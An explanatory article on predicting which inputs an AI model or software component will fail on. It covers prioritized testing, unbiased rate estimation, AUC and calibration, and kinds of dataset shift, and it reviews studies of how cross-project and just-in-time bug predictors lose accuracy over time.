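# Predicting where AI models will fail before testing them, and why the predictors go out of date

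## What a failure predictor does and how it can go wrong later

A failure predictor is a learned function that scores how likely an AI model is to fail on an input, before anyone runs the model on it. The input might be a question for a chatbot, a traffic scene for a driving system, or a request written to get past a safety filter. Developers can usually collect far more inputs than they can test. In prioritized testing, they start with the inputs the predictor scores as most likely to fail and work down the ranking until they have used up their testing budget, which is the number of inputs they can run and judge. Software engineers have long done the same with predictors that flag the code changes most likely to contain a bug.

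A predictor learns from the recorded failures of one or more source models. Developers then apply it to a target model, the one they are testing now. The source and target may start out as the same model, but developers usually retrain, patch or replace the target over time. Attackers also change their methods. Unless someone rebuilds the predictor, it still reflects the failures it learned from.

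### Why rank inputs at all

Test inputs are easy to obtain, but judging a model's outputs takes much more work because a person has to do it. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, an early proposal to rank test inputs. If a program could supply the correct answers automatically, nobody would need the neural network.

With AI agents, running the test costs money too. An agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps on one task, with at least one model call per step. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices collected from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models. One pass over the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. A team that is tuning an agent may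 repeat such a pass dozens of times. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that graders also cost money, and that they often have to be experts in the subject when no established benchmark exists.

Serious failures are also rare, so testers need many more runs to measure how often they happen. If a model fails with probability p on each run, n runs produce np failures on average, and the relative error of the measured rate is roughly 1/√(np). If failures become ten times rarer, a tester needs ten times as many runs to keep the same relative error.

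Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, for example, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures. That result rules out failure rates above about 0.15% (at 95% confidence), but it doesn't show how far below that the rate is or whether the fine-tuning helped. Telling the original and fine-tuned models apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

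Zeros of this kind are less reassuring than they seem, because a model handles far more requests in deployment than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts the gap at many orders of magnitude, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour not seen during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about ten failures a day.

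Ranking prompts helps if the failures cluster in recognizable kinds of input. It does not help in the token example, where the prompt is always the same and the failure is rare because the model's output varies at random from run to run.

### The model is part of the definition

A failure predictor is an estimate of

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x, M)$$

where x is the input and M is the model. Researchers in AI evaluation call the same kind of function an assessor, usually with success in place of failure. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an assessor predicts the result on a single task without running the system, and developers can build one for a single system or for several. *Beyond the high score* (2025) writes both arguments out: the assessor estimates the distribution of results given a description of the system and a description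 of the task.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors of language models, writes each assessor as a function of the input's features alone, without the model M, because it pairs each assessor with one model. M still determines every label in the training data, since the assessor learns which questions that particular model got wrong. If M is replaced with a new model, a predictor that was correct can become wrong even though the inputs haven't changed.

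Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave the same questions to the old and new versions of open models in five ordinary version updates, and counted the questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the new version got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly, although overall accuracy rose in four of the five updates. For example, on a question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which matches the answer key, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

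A predictor that had memorized every question Qwen2.5 got wrong would be perfect for Qwen2.5, but that update to Qwen3 would make it out of date. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong and correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. The memorized list would therefore miss about 22% of Qwen3's failures and send testers to about 430 questions that Qwen3 answers correctly.

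These figures probably overstate what happens on tasks a model does well. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got well under half of the exam right, so many of the flips may be one guess replacing another. Sheng and Lu found that flips on this exam were concentrated among questions where the old version had low confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 mostly solved, the same update made only 31 of 1,196 correct answers (2.6%) wrong.

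### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 inputs and the target model would fail on 200 of them, or 2%, but the developer doesn't know which. A predictor ranks all 10,000 from most to least likely to fail, and the top 1,000 contain 120 of the failures.

| | Inputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| The rest | 9,000 | 80 | about 0.9% |
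| All inputs | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Recall is the share of all failures found among the selected inputs, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Lift is the failure rate among the selected inputs divided by the failure rate among all inputs, here 12% over 2%, or 6. Dividing recall by the share of inputs tested, 60% over 10%, gives the same number. A random choice of 1,000 inputs would have included about 20 failures. A lift of 6 is good here, but the best possible predictor would have put all 200 failures in the top 1,000, for a lift of 10.

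At $1.43 a task, the lowest of the SWE-bench Verified prices above, the full set costs about $14,300 to run and the top group about $1,430. A developer who runs only the top group misses the 80 failures in the other 9,000 inputs.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers use a predictor to find some failures, so that developers can study and fix them. They also use it to help estimate how often the model fails, which requires more of the predictor.

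In the example, a tester who runs the top 1,000 has 120 failures to work with, which serves the first purpose very well. But if the tester reports the failure rate of those runs as the model's failure rate, the reported figure will be 12% when the true rate is 2%. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a plain average over deliberately chosen inputs is a biased estimate. In the experiments in *Active Testing* (2021), the selected tests clearly overestimated the model's error when no correction was applied.

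The standard correction is to select at random, but with a higher chance for higher scores, and then to weight each result by the inverse of its chance. If input i had chance πᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated rate over N inputs is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tested}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This estimate is right on average even when the predictor is poor, provided that every input had some chance of selection. A tester who takes only the top 1,000 inputs breaks that condition. The other 9,000 had no chance of selection, so no weighting can account for their 80 failures.

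Even when the condition holds, a poor predictor makes individual estimates vary widely. Suppose the predictor gave an input a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, and the input is selected and fails. It then counts as 1,000 failures, which adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate in a pool of 10,000. Liu and colleagues attributed the problems with language models to this effect. They used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose test questions for a larger one, and the weights magnified any disagreement between the two models about which questions were hard. Two weighted methods did no better than uniform random sampling on any of their benchmarks. Their own method groups the inputs by the smaller model's uncertainty and samples at random within each group. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average, which is useful but much less than a sixfold gain.

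*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares the two purposes, finding failures and estimating accuracy, on models that classify code. One task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, with a budget of 200 tests. A strategy that strongly favours high scores found about 97 failures, against about 41 for random sampling. Even after correction for the tests' unequal chances of selection, its estimate of the model's accuracy had a root mean squared error of 9.4 percentage points, against 2.5 for random sampling. A different strategy, which spreads its tests across low, middle and high scores, reduced the error to about 2 points but found only 39 to 42 failures, about as many as random sampling. The failure counts varied a lot between the three models in this task, one of which was 99% accurate and had few failures to find.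 Some strategies in the study did reasonably well at both purposes.

### AUC and calibration

Recall and lift depend on where the budget runs out. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores the whole ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input has a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With F for the failing inputs, G for the passing ones and s for the scores, the formula counts pairs and gives half credit for ties:

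$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|G|} \sum_{i \in F} \sum_{j \in G} \left[ \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\} \right]$$

If the predictor in the example has only two scores, one for the top 1,000 and one for the rest, its AUC is 0.755. With finer scores, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.96, depending on the order within each group, but recall and lift at 1,000 tests would not change. A tester therefore can't work out from a published AUC how many failures a given number of tests will find.

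Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted failure probabilities match observed failure rates. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, points out that an algorithm can separate the sick from the healthy well and still systematically overestimate the risk for every patient. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) shows algebraically how this can happen. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores preserves the order of every pair, so AUC doesn't change, but the rescaling can move the predicted probabilities far from the true values.

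The two-score predictor in the example is calibrated if it outputs 12% for the top group and 0.9% for the rest. Suppose a new version of the model fails half as often in both groups, 60 times in the top 1,000 and 40 times in the rest. Recall is still 60%, lift is still 6 and AUC barely changes, from 0.755 to 0.753. The predictor's ranking is the same, but it is no longer calibrated, because it still outputs 12% for the top group, where the observed failure rate is now 6%.

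Calibration can also hold while AUC drops. If the next batch for the original model contains only inputs that score 0.9%, the model fails on 0.9% of them and calibration is perfect. But because every input has the same score, the predictor can't help choose between them, and AUC drops to 0.5.

The Brier score, a common summary, combines the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that its scale depends on how common failures are, and when failures are rare, a good predictor scores only slightly better than an uninformative one. In the example, the predictor scores 0.0185, against 0.0196 for one that outputs 2% for every input.

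### Three kinds of shift

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows a widely used scheme in which "dataset shift" means any change in the data, and narrower terms refer to specific kinds, including the two just described.

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur and how often, while the relation between input and failure stays the same. For example, law firms might start using a chatbot, so that long contracts grow from a twentieth of its traffic to a third. The chatbot still fails on contracts at the same rate, but its overall failure rate may change because contracts make up more of its traffic. A predictor can stay accurate if its training data included enough contracts for it to score them properly. With only a handful, its scores for contracts were always close to guesses, which becomes noticeable once contracts are common.

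In prior probability shift, the overall failure rate changes but the failures look the same. For example, safety training might halve a model's failures on every kind of request. The predictor still ranks requests well, but its probabilities become too high. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a repair that uses Bayes' theorem to rescale each prediction to the new overall rate, which someone has to know. In the halved example, this turns the 12% into 6.3%, close to the observed 6%. The small gap arises because the textbook definition of this shift can't hold exactly when the set of inputs is fixed, though it comes close when failures are rare.

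Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between an input's features and whether the model fails on it. The question about the loudest animal is a small example, because the old model passes and the new one fails on the same wording. When many inputs switch places like this, the predictor's ranking is wrong and rescaling its scores won't fix it, so the developer needs fresh failures from the new model. Strictly speaking, a change in the overall failure rate also alters this relation, but evenly enough to correct with one number.

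Papers on software bugs often use "concept drift" for all three. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, deliberately uses the broad meaning because so many publications already do. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) defines the term as any change over time in the statistical properties of a stream of data. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Zhao and Chen, 2023) also counts a change in the share of code changes that are defective. So a report of "concept drift" in a bug predictor may mean only that bugs became rarer, and that the predictor's ranking is as good as before.

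### What changes in practice

Real changes tend to combine these shifts, in a mix that depends on the cause. A team with no failure records of its own may borrow a predictor from another software project, where both the code and the programmers differ. Within one project, both also change over time, but more slowly. An AI model changes when developers train it further, or when they repeat the training with the same data and design but different random numbers. Replacing a model with a stronger one usually lowers the failure rate and may move the remaining failures to different inputs. A patch, which is further training or an added filter meant to remove known failures, targets the failures that testers found with the predictor's help. Of these causes, only an adapting attacker deliberately changes the inputs, writing new requests after seeing which ones no longer work.

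## Predicting bugs in one software project from another

Software engineers were already building failure predictors in the 1990s and called the work defect prediction. The inputs are pieces of a program, such as files or larger components, and a piece counts as a failure if it contains a bug. A script computes features of each piece from the code and its history: its length, the number of separate paths through it (its cyclomatic complexity), the number of lines changed recently, and the number of bugs testers found in it before release. The labels come later, when people report bugs and developers record which files they fixed. Reviewers use the predictor's ranking to decide which files to read first.

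A new project has no bug history, and many older projects never kept usable records. Their developers can instead train a predictor on another project's bugs. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues (2009), in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, describe a Turkish software company without usable bug records. They trained a predictor on NASA data and applied it to the company's code. The company checked the flagged code, found bugs there, and asked for more studies.

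### 622 borrowed predictors

Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project defect prediction*, tested how often a bug predictor trained on one project works on another. They collected 28 datasets from 12 systems, including the Firefox and Internet Explorer browsers, the Windows kernel, the SQL Server database and the Eclipse programming tool. They trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on another for 622 pairs, leaving out invalid pairs such as training on a later version of Eclipse and testing on an earlier one. They mostly used features relative to code size, such as changed lines or earlier bugs per line, to make large and small systems easier to compare.

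These predictors labeled each piece of code as defective or not. Zimmermann and colleagues measured recall, precision (the share of flagged pieces that really are defective) and accuracy (the share of all labels that are correct), and counted a pair as a success if all three were above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

Prediction between the two browsers worked much better in one direction than the other. A predictor trained on Firefox had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88 on Internet Explorer, so for every 100 defective pieces of Internet Explorer, it flagged about 116 pieces and was right about 88 of them. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so for every 100 defective pieces of Firefox, it flagged about seven and was right about four.

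A similarity score between the two projects couldn't have predicted this difference, because the score is the same in both directions. The slides on the experiment include the question of why the reverse direction fails, but no answer. The Internet Explorer predictor may have ranked Firefox's code badly, or it may have ranked the code tolerably but used a cut-off so high that almost nothing crossed it. In the second case, a team that ignored the cut-off and worked down the ranking would have done much better than the recall of 0.04 suggests.

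Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for project traits that helped a predictor trained on one project work on another. For each pair of projects, they compared traits such as domain, programming language, company and development process. They ran 375 significance tests and corrected for the number of tests. Sharing a domain raised accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall. Sharing a programming language raised accuracy but lowered recall. Precision and recall both rose when both projects used code reviews, and when the test project had more earlier bugs per line than the training project.

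Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that choosing a project from the same domain, or with the same process, is not enough to get accurate predictions. They built decision trees that use several project traits to estimate how well a predictor trained on one project will work on another, before anyone trains it. The best combination of traits for recall reached 0.728, still below the threshold they had set.

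Most of the traits that raised recall in these tests lowered accuracy. That is what one would expect if they mainly changed how many files the predictor flagged, and did less to its ability to tell good files from bad. (If most files are clean, a predictor that flags more of them catches more bugs and also makes more mistakes.)

### Selecting and rescaling the borrowed data

Turhan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on seven NASA projects. For each project, they trained one predictor on 90% of its own modules (small units of code, such as functions) and another on all the modules of the other six projects, then tested both on the remaining 10%. Predictors trained on a project's own data had a median detection rate (recall) of 75% and a median false alarm rate (the share of clean modules wrongly flagged) of 29%. Using the other projects' data raised detection to 97% but also raised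 false alarms to 64%. The researchers showed these results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept so many false alarms.

The remedy was to train the predictor only on borrowed modules that resemble the target project's. For each module in the target project, a program selects the 10 borrowed modules with the most similar features. The method needs the target project's code but not its bug records. The table gives the medians for three of the projects. The lift figures are rough calculations from those medians and each project's share of defective modules.

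| Project | All borrowed data | Most similar borrowed data | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion experiment | 90% detected, 68% false alarms, lift 1.3 | 68%, 33%, lift 1.9 | 50%, 26%, lift 1.8 |
| Satellite flight software | 99%, 94%, lift 1.0 | 77%, 48%, lift 1.5 | 62%, 28%, lift 2.0 |
| Ground data storage | 94%, 60%, lift 1.4 | 65%, 24%, lift 2.1 | 82%, 35%, lift 1.9 |

On the satellite software, the predictor trained on all the borrowed data detected 99% of the defective modules because it flagged nearly everything, which made it about as useful as picking modules at random. Its cut-off was far too low, whereas with Firefox the cut-off may have been too high. Training only on similar modules removed much of the excess flagging. Compared with a predictor trained on the project's own data, this one had a higher detection rate and more false alarms in three of the seven projects, and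 both were lower in the other four. Turhan and colleagues still preferred a project's own data where it existed.

They also found that a project needs little data of its own. In five of the seven projects, a predictor trained on 100 of the project's own modules did as well as one trained on more, and the other two needed 200 or 300. They estimated that a team could build and test 100 modules in about two to four person-months, so they advised new projects to start with selected data from other projects, record their own bugs in the meantime, and switch to their own data after a few months. But those 100 modules were a random sample from a finished project, and the first 100 that a team writes may not be typical of later ones.

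In 2009, Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed rescaling the features instead. Their method takes the logarithm of each feature and shifts it so that the two projects have the same median. Suppose the median file has 200 lines in the source project and 50 in the target. A 400-line file in the source, twice the median, then counts as roughly a 100-line file in the target. This helps if bugs tend to occur in files that are unusually long for their project, but not if long files are risky in one project and safe in the other.

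Many more methods followed, but researchers rarely tested them against each other. According to *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017), other publications had reused only ten of them. To compare them directly, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski rebuilt 24 of the methods and ran them on 86 software releases from five public collections in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (2017).

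They first applied the 0.75 standard of Zimmermann and colleagues. On 76 of the 86 releases, none of the 24 approaches met it. Nine of the ten exceptions had fewer than 100 pieces of code, where a good score can easily be luck. The best approaches met the standard on four releases each, and so did a baseline that calls every file defective. That baseline has perfect recall and meets the standard whenever at least three quarters of the files are defective.

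Predictors trained on a project's own data rarely passed either. The best learning algorithm passed on 11 of the 86 releases, even though the test was made easier by drawing training and test files from the same release. The 3.4% success rate therefore reflects the strict passing standard as much as the use of data from other projects. A fairer comparison is four releases passed with other projects' data against 11 with a project's own.

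Within a month of the benchmark's appearance online, another researcher noticed an inconsistency in its ranking of the approaches, which came from a statistical mistake. Herbold and colleagues published a new ranking in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017). Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling stayed first on an average of four measures, with a project's own data close behind. Borrowed data looks better when measured by AUC, which ignores the cut-off. On three of the collections, rescaled data had mean AUCs of 0.77, 0.68 and 0.74, against 0.79, 0.86 and 0.83 for a project's own data. The rankings learned from borrowed data were clearly better than chance, and on one collection almost as good as the local ones. Using all the borrowed data untreated beat 17 of the published approaches and lost to six.

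### Whether the ranking saves any work

A predictor can have a respectable AUC and still save reviewers no time. Herbold's *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (2018) tested 26 approaches on 67 releases with three measures of cost, and again included the baseline that labels everything defective. The baseline's average ranking was 0.994, where 1 means that no approach did significantly better on any measure. Only one of the 26 approaches beat it on any measure, and only on one of the two data collections.

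The first measure makes this result almost inevitable. Herbold assumed that missing a defect costs as much as 15 needless reviews, the low end of published estimates. At that ratio, a file is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 in 16 (about 6%) chance of being defective. In the two collections, 34% and 17% of the files were defective. A predictor could save money only by finding files that were much safer than average and being right about nearly all of them.

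The second measure is closer to prioritized testing. Reviewers read files in the predictor's order until they have covered 20% of the code, and the score is the share of defects they find. The baseline labels every file defective, so all the files are tied. Herbold broke ties by putting the smallest file first, which made the baseline a ranking by size. It scored 34% on one collection and 32% on the other, a lift of about 1.7 and 1.6 per line read. Nine of the published approaches did equally well, but Herbold found that they also gave nearly every file the same label, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of their order.

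Smallest-first probably does well because the budget is in lines of code. A long file may be more likely to contain a bug, but it uses more of the budget. Ranking files only by their chance of containing a bug doesn't account for this, and most of the 26 approaches were designed without any measure of cost. The approaches' ranking on the cost measures was almost uncorrelated with their ranking on AUC and similar measures (−0.047, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse).

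Newer methods haven't yet changed this. Avelino, Junior and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, train many small predictors on borrowed projects and choose among them separately for each module. Their system finds similar modules with known labels in other borrowed projects and uses the predictors that did best on those. It matched or beat its rivals in most comparisons across 82 releases. But four of the five rivals date from 2008 to 2011, and the choice of those four follows Herbold's original ranking, before the correction moved two of them well down. The evaluation used AUC, false alarms and a combination of precision and recall, but did not measure reviewing effort, so it doesn't show whether the new method would beat reading the smallest files first.

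### What is different for AI models

Two software projects, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, have no files in common, so a predictor trained on one and used on the other has to rely on features of the files. Different teams produce these features in different ways and sometimes don't record them at all. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026), a comparison of 16 learning algorithms, leaves one public collection out of its cross-project tests because the collection's two groups of datasets have no features in common.

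A tester can run two AI models on identical inputs. The features of a question are the same whichever model answers it, so if the pool of inputs stays the same, the two remedies from software, rescaling and selecting similar data, have nothing to correct. The set of inputs that fail can still change, and the tester can measure that directly, as Sheng and Lu did with old and new versions of language models. Neither remedy would help with such a change, because both adjust the borrowed data without using any of the target's failures.

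New failures from the target would help, but 100 test results may not include enough of them. In the NASA projects, 7% to 32% of modules were defective, so 100 modules included at least about seven defective ones to learn from. If an AI model fails on 2% of inputs, 100 tests would produce about two failures.

Herbold's cost result applies more directly to AI testing. Agent tasks also vary widely in cost, so testers who follow a predictor that ranks the longest tasks first may find fewer failures for the same money than if they ran the cheapest tasks first. Before relying on the predictor, a developer can compare the two orders on past results at the same total cost.

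## Bug predictors on the same project as it ages

A team that trains a predictor on its own project's bugs avoids the problems of borrowing from another project, but the project keeps changing. Programmers come and go, the code grows, and the team may change how it reviews new work. The main evidence on how predictors age comes from just-in-time prediction, which scores each code change when a programmer submits it, rather than whole files before a release.

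McIntosh and Kamei's *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018) is the study that later researchers have tried to replicate. In a short summary of it, McIntosh and Kamei explain why scoring single changes is convenient. A change is usually smaller than a module, so there is less to inspect. It also has only one author, who can look for the problem while they still remember the reasons for the change.

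The features include the change's size in lines, how many files and directories it touches, how often programmers have changed those files before, the author's and reviewer's experience, and how long the review took. The labels come from a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. When someone fixes a bug, a script finds the earlier change that last touched the repaired lines and labels it as the one that introduced the bug. Every other change counts as clean.

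### Qt and OpenStack

McIntosh and Kamei collected 37,524 changes, dating from 2011 to early 2014, from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a cloud computing system. They divided each project's history into three-month periods, and separately into six-month periods. For each period, they trained one predictor on that period alone and another on all the data up to its end, then tested both on later periods. The predictors were a form of logistic regression that allows curved relations between a feature and the risk of a bug.

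The predictors' AUC and Brier score (where lower is better) both got considerably worse within a year after training. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2020) later reworked the OpenStack half of the data. It puts the original loss there at 3 to 34 points of AUC (a point is 0.01) after a year for predictors trained on a single period.

McIntosh and Kamei also found that the share of the predictor's total explanatory power that came from each group of features changed over time. In the three-month OpenStack predictors, the share for size ranged from 3% to 37% across periods. The share for review features, such as the number of revisions and the length of the review, ranged from 2% to 59%. With six-month periods, the ranges were narrower, at 16% to 25% for size and 8% to 38% for review.

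Based on this, McIntosh and Kamei recommend that teams retrain their predictors on data from the last three months, but base plans for improving quality on predictors trained on six months of data or more. The recommendations differ because the predictors have different uses. A predictor used for ranking only has to work on the next few weeks of changes, and it can do so even if it attributes risk to the wrong feature. For example, large changes tend to touch many files and may take longer to review, so a predictor could rely on size, number of files or review time.

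A manager who is deciding whether to demand longer reviews does need to know which feature matters, and the policy may last for years. Going by a single quarter, the manager might conclude that review was the most important thing about a change or that it hardly mattered. (Even a stable weight only shows that a feature goes along with bugs. Difficult changes may get long reviews because they are difficult.)

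### Removing bugs that no change introduced

If a program breaks because an outside library changed, no change in the project introduced the bug, but the labeling script still wrongly marks whichever change last touched the repaired lines as the cause. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues call these extrinsic bugs. They spent more than 250 hours manually sorting the 1,880 OpenStack bug reports used in the original study. They classed 212 (11%) as extrinsic and another 548 (29%) as clean-ups, typos in comments and other non-bugs.

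They then stopped labeling code changes as the cause of the 212 extrinsic bugs and repeated the original procedure. AUC rose by up to 16 points, and the loss after a year was 8 to 19 points instead of 3 to 34. They used the corrected labels for testing as well as training, so part of the improvement may come from a fairer test.

Even the smaller figure probably overstates how fast the predictors aged, because it measures the loss from a predictor's AUC on its own training period. Predictors nearly always do better on data they have already learned from. The one trained on the first quarter had an AUC of 0.86 on that quarter, 0.68 on the next and 0.67 a year later, so nearly all of its loss was there from the first new quarter. A better comparison keeps the test quarter the same and varies the age of the predictor. These are the AUCs that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues report for predictors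 trained on a single quarter:

| Test quarter | Trained on the quarter before | Trained on the quarter a year before |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 7th | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 8th | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 9th | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The older predictor was worse every time, but by only 2 points in the last three quarters. The two large gaps came from predictors trained on the first two quarters of data, when OpenStack was less than two years old. This may be because young projects change faster.

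The predictor from the second quarter aged worst. Seven quarters later its AUC was 0.60, so a team could still have got some use out of its ranking. But its Brier score was 0.34, so its probabilities were less accurate than predicting 50% for every change, which scores 0.25.

The feature weights also kept changing, though less than before. Depending on the quarter, size now accounted for 20% to 49% of the explanatory power, and review for 6% to 26%. McIntosh and Kamei had suggested that expertise might matter more as a system ages, but in the corrected OpenStack data, the code author's experience never accounted for more than 2%, and the reviewer's ranged from 2% to 16% with no steady trend.

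The corrected data only partly support the advice to use longer histories for quality plans. The 49% weight for size came in the fifth quarter. A predictor trained on that quarter alone overstated the weight of size in later quarters by up to 29 points, while one trained on all five quarters overstated it by at most 9. A longer history therefore protects a team from reading too much into one odd quarter. But longer histories did not predict the jump in the fifth quarter, when every earlier predictor underestimated the weight of size by 18 to 29 points, however much history it used.

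### Four slower projects

Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, first reran the original analysis on Qt and OpenStack and got the same results. They then tried four other projects: Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the Eclipse programming tool. These projects have longer histories, between six and 14 years each, and contain 218,342 changes in total. The researchers used six-month periods and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

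On these projects they found no consistent decline with age. Switching back to logistic regression made no difference, so the new learning algorithm was not the reason. They concluded that time does not affect predictive power, which seems too strong. In their Eclipse example, a predictor trained on the second period had an AUC of 0.69 in the seventh, against 0.73 for one trained on the sixth. Four points over two years is small, but it isn't far from what predictors on OpenStack lost once the project was past its first quarters. They mostly found that AUC depended more on the test period than on the training period.

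The choice of projects probably explains much of the disagreement. McIntosh and Kamei picked Qt and OpenStack partly because they were changing rapidly, while Jahanshahi and colleagues say their four projects were not changing rapidly. Jahanshahi and colleagues also excluded the first training period before concluding that old and new data were hard to tell apart. That exclusion fits the pattern in OpenStack, where early predictors lost accuracy over time.

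The two sets of projects also differ in how much history is best to train on. Recent data worked better on Qt and OpenStack, but on the other four projects, using all the earlier data raised AUC by 1 to 2 points over using the last six months. Jahanshahi and colleagues count this as an improvement on all four, but the Brier score improved on only two and got slightly worse on the other two.

As a compromise, they sampled more heavily from recent periods. With five periods of history, they took all the changes from the newest, 80% from the one before it, and so on down to 20% from the oldest. This improved the Brier score, but the differences in AUC were too small to tell which approach was better.

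Feature weights changed over time in every project. Size was usually the most important group of features in OpenStack, with or without extrinsic bugs, but not always in the four slower projects. Predictors lost accuracy after a year only on the fast-moving projects. Regular retraining still seems sensible because these predictors are small, though it won't always help. Zhao and Chen describe an earlier experiment on seven projects in which updating the predictor improved results on most but not all of them.

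### Why the newest labels are the least reliable

A change looks clean until someone finds a bug in it, which can take a long time. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* cites measurements by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who found delays from one day to more than 11 years. The median delay in a project was typically around 90 days or less. They suggested waiting 90 days before treating a change as clean, as a compromise between wrong labels and outdated ones.

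Suppose 100 out of 500 changes introduce a bug, and the median time to find a bug is 90 days. After 90 days, the team has found about 50 of the bugs, and the changes that introduced the other 50 are still labeled clean. The bug rate appears to be 10% when it is really 20%. If every bug were equally likely to be found early, a predictor trained on these labels would give probabilities half as high as they should be, but it could still rank the changes correctly. If subtle bugs take longer to find, the predictor will also rank the changes that introduced them too low.

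This makes the advice to train on the last three months harder to follow. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, following the original procedure, labeled the whole history first and then split it into periods. A predictor trained on one quarter could therefore learn from bugs that nobody had found by the end of that quarter. A team working in real time doesn't have those labels. If it waits 90 days for them, the newest three months it can train on are three to six months old.

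In a realistic test, the tester picks a date, trains the predictor only on labels that existed on that date, and tests it on later changes. The tester can then grade the predictions using everything people have learned since. Zhao and Chen note that researchers often shuffle the changes, so a predictor may train on changes made after the ones it is tested on. Even when researchers keep the changes in order, the training labels can reflect discoveries made after the chosen date. Song, Minku and Yao (2023) examine when such after-the-fact tests are valid in *On the validity of retrospective predictive performance evaluation procedures*.

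Late labels also delay the discovery that a predictor has gone out of date. The usual drift detectors track the predictor's error rate, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that they can only use cases whose labels have arrived. The measured error rate is therefore old, and it is also biased if the delay depends on the label or on the predictor's output.

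Bug prediction looks like a case of the second kind. A change is labeled buggy when someone finds a bug in it, but it is labeled clean only when the waiting time runs out without one. Reviewers may also look harder at the changes the predictor flags, and so find those bugs sooner. When the predictor correctly flags a change whose bug no one has found yet, the records show a false alarm.

### A drift detector that works without labels

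One way around the delay is to look for drift in something other than errors. In *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam watch the explanations of a predictor's scores. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a random forest on past changes with known labels.
2. Put the later changes in time order and divide them into groups of 100.
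3. For each change, use an explanation algorithm to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the score. A change might get a high score mostly because it touches a very long file, for example.
4. Use a statistical test to compare each group's explanations with those of earlier groups, one feature at a time, and count the significant differences.
5. Add up the counts for each group. In one example the totals for nine consecutive groups were 0, 1, 7, 0, 0, 11, 15, 54 and 53.
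6. Run the Page-Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when a series of numbers rises and stays up. In the example, the isolated 7 could be chance, but the run at the end suggests a real change.

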